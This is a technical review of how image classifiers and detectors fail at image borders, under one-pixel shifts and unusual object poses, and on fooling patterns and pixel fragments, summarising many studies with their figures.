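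The network without padding relied on height the most, although such networks scored lowest in the ramp test. In that test, the extra layer had to recover a position from the feature maps at every location, whereas with the coloured blocks the network needed only one response that was present for a block near the bottom and absent for one near the top. Such a response is easy to learn without padding, because filters never reach some positions near the border.

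The wider ring doesn't always hide position either. When Islam and colleagues applied their extra layer directly to photographs, the score for the ramp rose from 0.274 with one row of zeros to 0.397 with two. The coloured-block images had a black background, which is also 0, so the first layer's padding blended into it. Around a photograph, two rows of zeros stand out more than one.

Even so, the wider ring helped on real photographs when training data were scarce. With 50 ImageNet images per class, ResNet-50 classified 31.1 per cent of images correctly with the wider ring and 26.4 per cent with the usual one. With the full training set, the two were about equal. A small dataset contains more chance correlations between position and class, and a network that can detect position may learn them. With more data, these correlations average out. Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should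 use position if it does distinguish the classes.

Making the border unreliable during training also weakens the signal. In *Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023), Yang, Zhong and colleagues added the usual number of zeros to each feature map but randomly varied how many went on each side. In their version of the ramp test on VGG16, the score for a natural image fell from 0.411 to −0.116. With random padding in the first two padded layers, VGG16's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 12.41 to 10.54 per cent.

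The lost position information may not be the main reason for this gain. Uneven padding also shifts the contents of the feature map by up to a pixel, much as random cropping of the training images does. When the researchers already used random cropping, random padding reduced the error only from 10.54 to 10.08 per cent. They did not test objects near the border or train a detector, so it is unknown whether the method would reduce the losses in Mask R-CNN.

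### When padding improves predictions at the border

For some tasks, position is a useful clue. In a street scene, a grey area at the bottom of the frame is probably road and one at the top is probably sky. Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch to label every pixel in a photograph, with and without padding. They scored each version with the overlap measure used for the traffic-light boxes, applied to the labelled regions and averaged over the categories. This mean overlap was 23.1 per cent with padding and 12.3 per cent without.

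That comparison probably exaggerates the value of position information, because removing the padding also shrinks the feature maps, which makes it harder to label individual pixels. Islam and colleagues measured the effect of this shrinking in a related test in the 2021 paper. A smaller network scored 64.1 per cent with zero padding and 9.2 per cent without padding. Enlarging the unpadded maps to their original size raised the score to 61.9 per cent, so most of the loss in that test came from the smaller maps.

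The 2021 paper also divided the road scenes in the Cityscapes dataset into rings and scored the predictions in each one separately. The network was DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel, trained once with each method:

| Padding | Outermost 5% of the image | Next 5% | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 72.6% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Reflect | 71.9% | 72.0% | 73.9% |
| None | 63.7% | 66.4% | 69.1% |

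The outermost ring scores 1.4 points below the whole image with zeros, 2.0 with reflect padding and 5.4 with no padding. Removing the zeros did the most harm at the border, where it should have helped most if zeros only corrupted the border. It did harm there because, without padding, pixels near the border enter fewer of the filters' sums. Enlarging the maps may add to the problem, since Islam and colleagues note that it can shift the contents slightly and that this shift can be greatest at the border. Comparing zeros with reflect padding shows more clearly how much position information helps, because both keep the maps at full size. Their scores differ by only 0.7 points in the outermost ring, and the paper's table gives no spread over repeated training runs.

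For textures, however, reflect padding did better than zero padding. A patch of gravel or woven cloth looks much the same wherever it is in the frame, so its position is of little use in identifying it. Islam and colleagues trained three networks on each of two texture datasets, and reflect padding scored higher in all six comparisons. On one of the datasets, ResNet-50 scored 85.0 per cent with reflect padding and 81.7 per cent with zero padding.

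So padding can hurt performance on some tasks and help on others, but neither result explains what happened in Mask R-CNN. A detector may benefit from learning that aeroplanes tend to be high in the frame and still miss a small aeroplane in the corner.

### Training with objects in the corners

If photographer bias causes the losses, they should shrink when training objects appear near the border as often as elsewhere, even if the padding stays the same. Islam and colleagues created such training images by placing small CIFAR-10 pictures in random cells of a grid on a plain canvas. They trained ResNet-18 to classify the pictures and then tested it on every cell. With zero padding, accuracy on a 3 by 3 grid, where eight of the nine cells touch the border, was between 82.4 and 82.9 per cent, depending on the colour of the canvas. On a 13 by 13 grid, where most cells are in the interior, it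 was between 79.7 and 81.7 per cent.

A severe loss at the border would have lowered the first set of figures more than the second. The opposite happened, so zero padding doesn't seem to cause large losses when training covers every position. However, the pictures on the smaller grid take up a third of the frame's width, and Mask R-CNN had little trouble with large objects. The pictures on the larger grid are relatively small, but only 48 of its 169 cells touch the border, so the average could hide a loss of several points there.

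Without padding, accuracy on the 13 by 13 grid was 78.8 per cent on a black canvas but 24.9 per cent on a white one. A black canvas consists of zeros, so it can partly replace the missing padding.

More recent evidence comes from Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted each object back at a chosen size in either the centre or the top right corner. They tested convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. With objects 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, the accuracies were:

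| Network | Type | Centre | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | Modern convolutional | 59.62% | 50.14% |
| ResNet-50 | Older convolutional | 45.79% | 36.74% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 44.78% | 39.37% |
| MViTv2 | Transformer | 41.44% | 31.38% |
| Hiera-Base | Transformer | 49.45% | 34.34% |

All of them did worse in the corner. ViT-Base doesn't pass padded feature maps from layer to layer, so zero padding cannot explain its loss of more than five points. But it receives a code for the position of each patch, so it can learn from its training images that corners seldom matter. As in Mask R-CNN, the loss was smaller for larger objects. At 112 pixels, it was 2.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.9 for ViT-Base.

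Fatima and colleagues moved the object, which also changed its immediate background. Moving the frame avoids this problem. Most of the objects came from near the centre of their photographs, where the surroundings suited them, so a fish pasted over the sky in a corner may be harder to recognise because of the mismatched background. When the researchers put 112-pixel objects on random backgrounds instead, ResNet-50 scored almost the same in the centre (55.85 per cent) and the corner (55.62 per cent).

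They also trained ResNet-50 further on images in which each position (centre or corner), object size and type of background appeared equally often. For 56-pixel objects on their own backgrounds, accuracy rose to 62.25 per cent in the centre and 60.8 per cent in the corner, which narrowed the gap from nine points to about one and a half. This changed the training images but not the network's design, so most of the original gap cannot have been an unavoidable effect of padding. But the researchers trained and tested the network on the same two positions, so its accuracy elsewhere along the border is unknown.

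*Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a broader study of ten detectors and five datasets. It calculated average precision separately for objects centred in different zones of the frame. For one detector on a standard set of photographs, average precision was 15.4 points lower in the outermost zone than in the innermost. There appears to be no comparable measurement of detectors from 2025 or 2026.

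Zheng and colleagues propose a third explanation, that objects photographed near the border differ in appearance from those photographed at the centre in ways that people don't notice. They report that moving objects towards the centre did not reliably improve detection. This conflicts with the Mask R-CNN results, where the same object became harder to detect as it moved closer to the border. Both findings could be true if position itself mainly affects small objects close to the border, and the gap between zones in ordinary photographs also reflects differences between the objects.

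Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies the training positions and the padding independently. Wloka and Tsotsos already call for retraining the network with each padding method. Half of those networks should be trained on ordinary photographs and the other half on images in which objects are equally common at every distance from the border. Each combination would need several random seeds, and the moving-frame test could then measure how much each network loses as objects move towards the border.

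If padding alone causes the losses, they should shrink when the padding changes but remain when object positions are balanced in the training images. If the network uses the padding to detect position and has learned not to predict objects near the border, either change should remove most of the losses. If the losses persist under every combination of padding and training positions, the most likely cause is the scenery that the frame cuts off. Alsallakh and colleagues changed only the padding in their traffic-light detector, and Fatima and colleagues changed only the training images of their classifier. Both changes helped, which suggests that both causes are real, but the studies used different networks and tasks, so they cannot show how much of Mask R-CNN's loss is due to each.

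## Familiar objects shifted by a pixel or turned to an unusual pose

A network can also change its answer when an object well away from the border moves by a single pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often this happens. They made two versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one pixel apart in position or size, and ran both through six pretrained classifiers from the Keras and PyTorch libraries.

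For the crop test, they cut a random square out of the photograph, as the usual training procedure does, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. For the canvas test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel. They also tried a canvas that continued the photograph's colours, and a version in which the photograph stayed in place but grew by one pixel. People cannot see the difference between the two images in a pair. The top prediction changed in the following share of pairs:

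| Network | Crop test | Black canvas |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The Keras version of ResNet-50 was the worst of these, but the PyTorch version changed its answer less than half as often in the crop test, so architecture alone doesn't determine how fragile a network is. On the black canvas, the Keras ResNet-50's probability for its original answer moved by 0.093 on average, so the changes weren't all near ties between two classes.

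Azulay and Weiss applied the same small change to every image, instead of searching for shifts that would fool the networks, as researchers do when they construct adversarial examples. If a network's prediction changed, at least one of the two predictions was wrong, unless the photograph showed two objects that the network has labels for.

### How downsampling magnifies a small shift

The row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 is a pattern of fine stripes. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every other value, starting with the first, so it outputs 1, 1, 1. If the same stripes move by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the layer outputs 0, 0, 0 instead.

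This error, called aliasing, occurs when a pattern too fine for the sampling grid appears in the samples as a coarser one, in this case a uniform row. The sampling theorem from signal processing requires at least two samples for each repetition of the finest pattern. These stripes repeat every two pixels, so a stride of 2 takes only one sample per repetition.

The standard remedy is to blur before sampling. The filter (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) gives 0/4 + 1/2 + 0/4 = 1/2 wherever the row has a 1, and 1/4 + 0/2 + 1/4 = 1/2 wherever it has a 0. The blurred row is therefore 1/2 everywhere in the interior, so sampling it gives the same result before and after the shift. The blur removes the stripes, which a layer with a stride of 2 could not have represented correctly anyway.

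Azulay and Weiss show why this would make a whole classifier stable if it worked at every layer. Let r(x) be the value of a feature map at position x, and suppose the network keeps only the positions x_i. If the map is smooth enough, the missing values can be calculated from the ones it keeps:

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i)

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

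Σ_x r(x) = K Σ_i r(x_i)

where K is a constant. Away from the border, moving the object only moves the values of r, so the sum on the left stays the same. The sum of the retained values must then stay the same too, and so must their average, which many classifiers use for their final scores.

Ordinary networks don't meet this condition. InceptionResNetV2, one of the six, reduces the image by a total factor of 60, so exact invariance is guaranteed only when the image moves by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the feature maps of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5 per cent of the time with early layers, and more often with deeper ones.

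### Blurring inside the network

Max pooling finds the largest value in a small window at every position, then keeps only every second result. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) added the missing blur between these two steps.

Zhang's example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max pooling with a window of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) blur, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, a much smaller difference. For a convolution with a stride of 2, Zhang ran the filter at every position, applied ReLU, blurred the result, and kept every second value.

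He retrained several networks on ImageNet with this change. Consistency in the table is how often a network gave the same label to two differently shifted crops of an image, whether or not the label was right.

| Network | Accuracy without blur | Accuracy with blur | Consistency without blur | Consistency with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 56.90% | 78.18% | 82.15% |
| VGG16 | 71.59% | 72.20% | 88.52% | 89.60% |
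| ResNet-18 | 69.74% | 71.69% | 85.11% | 87.51% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16% | 76.83% | 89.20% | 90.91% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43% | 75.14% | 88.81% | 89.78% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.88% | 72.59% | 86.50% | 87.46% |

Blurring removes information, so the gains in accuracy surprised Zhang. ResNet-50 gained 0.67 points, more than the 0.25-point spread between Liu and colleagues' repeated training runs. A wider blur with five weights raised ResNet-50's consistency further, to 91.31 per cent, which means it still gave two crops of the same image different labels about one time in eleven.

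The gain is limited partly because ReLU can undo the effect of the blur. In an example adapted from Azulay and Weiss, a row has a single 1 in the fourth of seven positions, and a copy has the 1 in the third. Blurring with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for the original and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the copy. Both add up to 8, as expected from the theory. But if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies ReLU, the original becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and the copy becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the network responds to the feature in only one of the two positions.

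Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, which blur feature maps before downsampling, and found that shifting an image by one pixel on a black canvas still changed the network's answer about 15 per cent of the time. Removing all downsampling solved the problem for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with no real loss of accuracy, but it takes too much computation to be practical for large images.

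Later work has tried other repairs. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) lists learned blur filters, wavelets and frequency-based downsampling. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) replaces the fixed sampling grid with one that adapts to the feature map. For the striped row, keeping whichever set of alternate values has the larger sum would give 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. The 2020 paper's tests used circular padding and wrapped pixels shifted off one side of the image around to the other, so they exclude border effects.

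A real camera movement pushes part of the scene out of view instead. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) simulated such movements and measured accuracy under the worst shift within a set range. Its transformer, designed to avoid aliasing, did better than several standard transformers and a version with the adaptive grid. Newer architectures alone have not removed the problem, but designing them to avoid aliasing can reduce it.

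### Why training on shifted images is not enough

Standard training uses random crops, so a network trains on the same photograph in many slightly different positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns to ignore shifts only in images that resemble the training photographs. In their tests, when the photograph was close to its normal size on the canvas, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10 per cent of the time. At around 100 pixels, the figure for the more modern networks was about 30 per cent.

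They also tested this without a canvas. They scored how typical each photograph was by how closely its features in ResNet-50 matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. In the crop test, the answer almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but it changed nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical, with similar rates across the three networks they compared. Because photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame with them, a centred close-up of a dog's face is more typical than a photograph of the same dog at a distance among other objects.

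Shifting an ordinary photograph by one pixel does not make it unfamiliar, and a person sees the same picture. If the shift changes a network's answer, the prediction was already unstable, most often because the photograph was unlike the network's training data. When one network was more confident about an image, its own prediction and those of the other networks were less sensitive to shifts of that image, but similarity to the training images predicted sensitivity better than confidence did.

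### Known objects in random poses

Turning an object changes the picture far more than a one-pixel shift does, even though the correct label stays the same. The new view may also be missing from ImageNet, which may have no photograph of an overturned school bus, for example. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested such views with detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, including vehicles, traffic lights and park benches. They first checked the 3D models in ordinary views against a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, labelled 83.2 per cent of these pictures correctly, with an average confidence of 0.78.

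They then chose rotations, positions and distances from the camera at random, and rendered three million pictures of each object under three levels of lighting. Inception-v3 classified only 3.09 per cent of the pictures correctly for the median object, 0.29 per cent for the jeep and 49.88 per cent for the umbrella. Changing the lighting made little difference.

These percentages do not measure how often a classifier would fail on the road, because poses such as an upside-down bus are rare there. They also combine the effects of pose and size, because many of the random distances made the object small, and most of the correct answers came from pictures in which the object was close. Alcorn and colleagues consider naming an object from an arbitrary pose to be an ill-posed task.

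In a second experiment, the researchers started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one property at a time. Rotating the object by about 8 degrees could cause an error, as could moving it sideways by two pixels or changing its size in the picture by 5.4 per cent. These are typical values for the smallest harmful changes they found, so other changes of the same size may not cause errors.

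Other checks also suggest that the unfamiliar view causes many of the errors. For several misclassified poses, the researchers found no similar view among the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the object's class. Balls, which look much the same from every side, were easier. The network misclassified only 4 or 5 per cent of random views of three footballs. It did worse on a volleyball and a table-tennis ball, at 47 and 48 per cent, but many of those errors were reasonable, such as calling the table-tennis ball a golf ball.

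Most of the errors on the 30 objects had low confidence. The median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the typical error but also the typical correct answer. Errors with confidence above 0.7 also occurred throughout the range of poses. Together, the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels at that level.

### Errors that different networks share

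Different networks misclassify many of the same unusual poses. Alcorn and colleagues took, for each object, 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, and gave them to two other networks trained on ImageNet. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 per cent of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4 per cent. This overlap suggests that the training data partly determines how networks label these strange views, since otherwise their errors should be unrelated.

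These figures are weak evidence that the networks have anything in common. AlexNet was wrong on 99.67 per cent of random poses, so it would have failed on nearly all of these regardless. The wrong labels themselves are better evidence. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1 per cent of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7 per cent of its own. Choosing at random from 1,000 equally likely classes would produce a match in about one error in a thousand. Networks favour some labels over others, which makes accidental matches more common, but matches in more than a quarter of ResNet-50's errors are hard to explain that way.

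YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different dataset, had trouble with the same poses. On the 13 objects for which it had a suitable label, it was right on 81.0 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but on only 24.5 per cent of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, used a measure that corrects for each network's overall error rate. Suppose one network is right on 80 per cent of images and another on 70 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 56 per cent and both wrong on 6 per cent, so they would match on 62 per cent by chance. The measure, error consistency, is

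κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The statistic κ measures how often two networks are both right or both wrong on the same pictures, beyond the agreement expected by chance from their accuracies. If chance agreement is 62 per cent and the networks match on 81 per cent of pictures, κ is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5. Across five large networks, some convolutional and some transformers, errors were significantly more consistent between networks than between networks and people who saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds. For example, the networks all labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matches, while most people recognised it.

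Shared errors are evidence that these predictions are not arbitrary. Something in the picture and in the training photographs pushes different networks towards the same mistake. But it doesn't completely determine the label, since 72 per cent of ResNet-50's errors had a different label from Inception-v3's. These comparisons are also between different architectures, so they do not show how much networks would disagree if only their seeds differed.

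### Training on the strange poses

The obvious remedy is to add the missing views to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified pictures of each of the 30 objects. They tested it on new random poses of those objects and on seven new objects from the same classes, such as a different school bus.

| Test objects | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
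|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

After retraining, the network recognised the 3D models it had trained on from almost any side, but it improved little on other objects of the same kind. The training setup may have contributed to this, because each object's strange poses formed a separate class, and the network could distinguish those classes from ordinary photographs by the plain grey background alone. It then needed only enough detail to tell the 30 objects apart. The researchers suspected that many more 3D models would help, but no suitable public collection existed at the time.

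### Larger training sets and newer models

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 classifiers on 17 objects, keeping each object's size fixed and turning it about one axis at a time. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower than on upright views. The best network, a large convolutional one trained with 300 million images, lost 14.5 points. Most networks trained on very large datasets did better than the rest, but whether a network used convolutions or transformers made little difference.

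All the networks performed worst when the object had turned 90 degrees out of the plane of the picture, which can hide its most recognisable parts. Training on rotated photographs helped with rotations within the picture but did not fully solve the problem of out-of-plane turns, because rotating a photograph never reveals another side of the object.

Accuracy fell further when changes were combined. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and varied their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, they could predict the accuracy under both changes by multiplying the accuracy under rotation alone by the accuracy under resizing alone, so accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 would give a prediction of 0.42. This helps explain the extremely low scores in the earlier experiment, which varied everything at once.

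Real footage was much easier to classify. On videos people filmed while walking around everyday objects, accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. However, such videos seldom show objects from unusual angles, such as a chair from underneath.

Ollikka and colleagues compared networks with people, using pictures of 51 objects and a choice of two labels, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows accuracy on the rotated objects:

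| Viewer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |

The five classifiers had averaged 99.6 per cent on upright objects. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified, which biases the test against networks. On the rest, people were still almost perfect, while the best of the five classifiers scored 82 per cent.

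Gemini came close to human accuracy on this test, but it is unclear why. Vision-language models process pictures and text together, so they can check the picture against the two suggested labels, and Gemini may also have had different training data. The test is small and covers models from 2024.

More recent studies suggest that models still struggle with viewpoint in other tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) gave vision-language models a demonstration of a task and asked them to judge from a picture how far the task had progressed. Most did substantially worse when the demonstration showed the task from a different viewpoint. *PoseBench* (2026) points out that the training objectives of widely used vision models almost never include explicit information about pose or 3D shape.

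Alcorn and colleagues suggested that 3D information would help, and *G³VLA* (2026) provides some support from robotics. Its baseline controller, trained with 16 camera positions, succeeded in 86.1 per cent of trials from those positions and 80.6 per cent from eight new ones. Adding 3D supervision raised these rates to 89.1 and 87.0 per cent, narrowing the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.1.

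## Confident classification of border fragments and meaningless patterns

The pose experiments used pictures of objects, such as an overturned school bus, and most of the wrong answers had low confidence. Networks can also be very confident about pictures in which people see no object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that two convolutional networks would classify with high confidence. The networks were LeNet, which misread 0.94 per cent of MNIST digits, and AlexNet, which misclassified 42.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

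### Patterns that evolve towards a class

Their main method was an evolutionary search that stored one picture for each class. At each step, it copied a stored picture, changed the copy at random and ran it through the network. If the network gave the copy a higher probability for some class than the picture stored for that class, the copy replaced that picture. The search selected pictures only by the network's output, so they did not have to resemble real objects.

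The researchers used two kinds of picture. In the first, each pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise, and the results looked like television static. In the second, a small mathematical function computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and the search altered the function. This produced symmetrical, repeating patterns.

In fewer than 50 generations, the search found images of static that LeNet assigned to each of the ten digit classes with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. Static was less effective on ImageNet, where the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99 per cent. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. This was slightly higher than AlexNet's median of 86.7 per cent on real photographs that it classified correctly, so confidence alone could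 not separate the patterns from photographs.

A third method, gradient ascent, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class, then changes all the pixels to raise that probability. Repeating this step produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence.

The regular patterns shared some features with the objects AlexNet classified them as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many patterns repeated such a feature several times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence a little. AlexNet evidently responded to typical colours and parts even when they did not form a whole object.

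Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these searches on two later networks and added a simpler one. It starts from a black image, sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random number, and keeps the change only if the probability of the target class rises. The table shows median confidence across the ImageNet classes:

| Network | Regular patterns, original search | Regular patterns, longer search | Few-pixel search | Pixels changed in few-pixel search |
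|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 79.48% | 92.41% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

ResNet-50 seemed fairly resistant to regular patterns until the search ran longer, so a low score may mean only that the search stopped early. All three designs date from 2012 to 2020, and the results do not show how newer models would respond.

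### An extra class for meaningless pictures

Nguyen and colleagues next tried to fix the problem by changing the training data. They put 6,000 evolved patterns into an eleventh class alongside the ten digits, trained a new network and searched again. They repeated this up to a fifteenth network, adding 1,000 new patterns each time. The search still found patterns that the last network labelled as digits with a median confidence of 99.15 per cent.

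On ImageNet, the same approach worked much better. After retraining with 9,000 patterns in a 1,001st class, the median confidence that a new search could reach fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 patterns from a public website into the extra class, although people had bred those patterns to look like recognisable things. It had learned to identify the pattern generator's style, which is easy to distinguish from photographs, rather than whether a picture shows anything.

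Gupta and colleagues also added a class for meaningless pictures, but retrained only the final layer of each network. ResNet-50's median confidence on static fell from 79.51 to 2.60 per cent. The few-pixel search, allowed three times as many attempts, still reached at least 97 per cent on all three networks. Retraining the final layer changes only the weighting of features the network already has, so this was a weaker remedy than training a whole new network.

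Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these confident answers are accidents that occur because the region of possible pictures a classifier labels "starfish" can be far larger than the part containing photographs of starfish. A search can move deep into that region, away from the boundaries with other classes, where confidence is high and there are no training images. (Hein and colleagues later proved that ReLU networks become confident far enough from the training data.) The retraining results fit this explanation, since new examples corrected the answers for similar pictures but did not change them elsewhere in the space.

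### Removing pixels from real photographs

Evolved patterns are entirely artificial, but in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with real photographs and removed pixels for as long as the network stayed confident.

Suppose an image has only four pixels, A, B, C and D, and the network classifies it with a confidence of 0.95. The procedure first masks each pixel on its own by replacing it with the average value over all images. If masking A gives a confidence of 0.96 and masking any other pixel gives a lower confidence, A stays masked. The procedure then tries the other three. Suppose it masks B next, which gives 0.97, then C, which gives 0.75, and finally D.

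The procedure then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. Pixel D alone gives a confidence of 0.75, which is too low, but C and D together give 0.97. These two pixels are a sufficient input subset, meaning that the network reaches the threshold on them alone. The procedure always keeps the combination of pixels that the network scores highest, so it also searches for confident answers, and confidence can rise as pixels disappear.

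An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion runs of the network, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of masking each pixel and removed 100 pixels at a time.

On CIFAR-10, with a confidence threshold of 0.99, the sufficient subsets for three networks averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 per cent of the image, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. Temperature scaling raised the averages for the two ResNets only to 2.9 and 3.5 per cent, so poor calibration explains little of the result for those networks. For Inception-v3 on ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.9, the average was 9.1 per cent, and class averages ranged from 1.1 per cent for bearskin hats to 40 per cent for English foxhounds.

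People had difficulty classifying such fragments. Four volunteers who saw CIFAR-10 images with only 5 per cent of the pixels left named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With half the pixels, they were right 68.2 per cent of the time.

### Fragments at the border

Many of the ImageNet fragments lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and table; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues mapped the fragments from 1,000 photographs and found them concentrated along the borders, although they give no overall percentage. They use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of the picture that contain nothing meaningful.

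However, the location of a fragment depends partly on the method. On CIFAR-10, the fragments for one network clustered along the bottom border because of how the procedure broke ties between equally good pixels. When ties were broken at random, the fragments moved towards the centre. The gradient method also produced fragments near the border on CIFAR-10, where the slower method mostly had not, and the ImageNet map relies on the gradient method. *EXP-CAM* (2025) used a different method to reduce a photograph of an otter to about 2 per cent of its pixels, mainly on the face and fur, and the network still assigned the same label with high confidence.

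A single photograph can contain several fragments that are each enough for the network to classify it confidently. If one of them is at the border and excludes the object, the network can classify the photograph without the object, but it may still use the object when given the whole photograph.

Fragment size is not yet a reliable warning of an error either. Carter and colleagues found smaller fragments in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, applied a similar idea to a range of newer architectures and found larger fragments in the misclassified images.

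### Can a new network learn from fragments?

Carter and colleagues argue that the fragments are real evidence of an image's class. If bamboo appears mainly in photographs of pandas, a network that responds to bamboo is using its training data correctly, and the fault lies with the dataset. To test this, they reduced every training and test image to the last pixels the procedure would remove, keeping 5 per cent of the pixels for CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent for ImageNet. They then trained new networks on these fragments alone and, as a baseline, trained others on the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

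The table shows accuracy on test images. The networks trained on fragments or random pixels had test images of the same kind.

| Network and dataset | Original network, whole images | Original network, fragments | New networks, fragments | New networks, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
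| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The new networks did almost as well on 5 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image as the original networks did on the whole image. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain statistical patterns that hold across the dataset.

But the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class. The original network's predictions determined which pixels were kept, in the test images as well as the training images. A new network could learn which arrangements of pixels go with which prediction, even if the pixels contained no other information about the object. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can leak the class.

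Carter and colleagues' figures suggest this happened. ResNet-20, a much smaller network than ResNet-18, scored 92.5 per cent when trained on whole images but 94.9 per cent when trained on fragments that ResNet-18 had selected. ResNet-18 scored 95.2 per cent on whole images but only 92.5 per cent on fragments that ResNet-20 had selected. In both cases, the accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels. It is hard to see why ResNet-20 would do better with a twentieth of each image than with all of it, unless the fragments encode ResNet-18's answers.

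Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem because no network selects them. Networks trained on them still classified about half of the CIFAR-10 images and more than half of the ImageNet images correctly, so a small share of the pixels carries information about the class. But random pixels fall on the object as well as the background, so this doesn't show that a network can learn from the background or border alone.

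### Strips of sky around aeroplanes

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence that a dataset can teach a network to rely on the border. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

The researchers had adapted a pretrained network to PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object. The network accepted only square images, so they shrank each photograph and filled the remaining strips by copying its border pixels outwards. This filler is part of the image that enters the network, unlike the zeros that convolutional layers add to their feature maps. For an aeroplane in flight, the filler was usually plain blue strips above and below the photograph.

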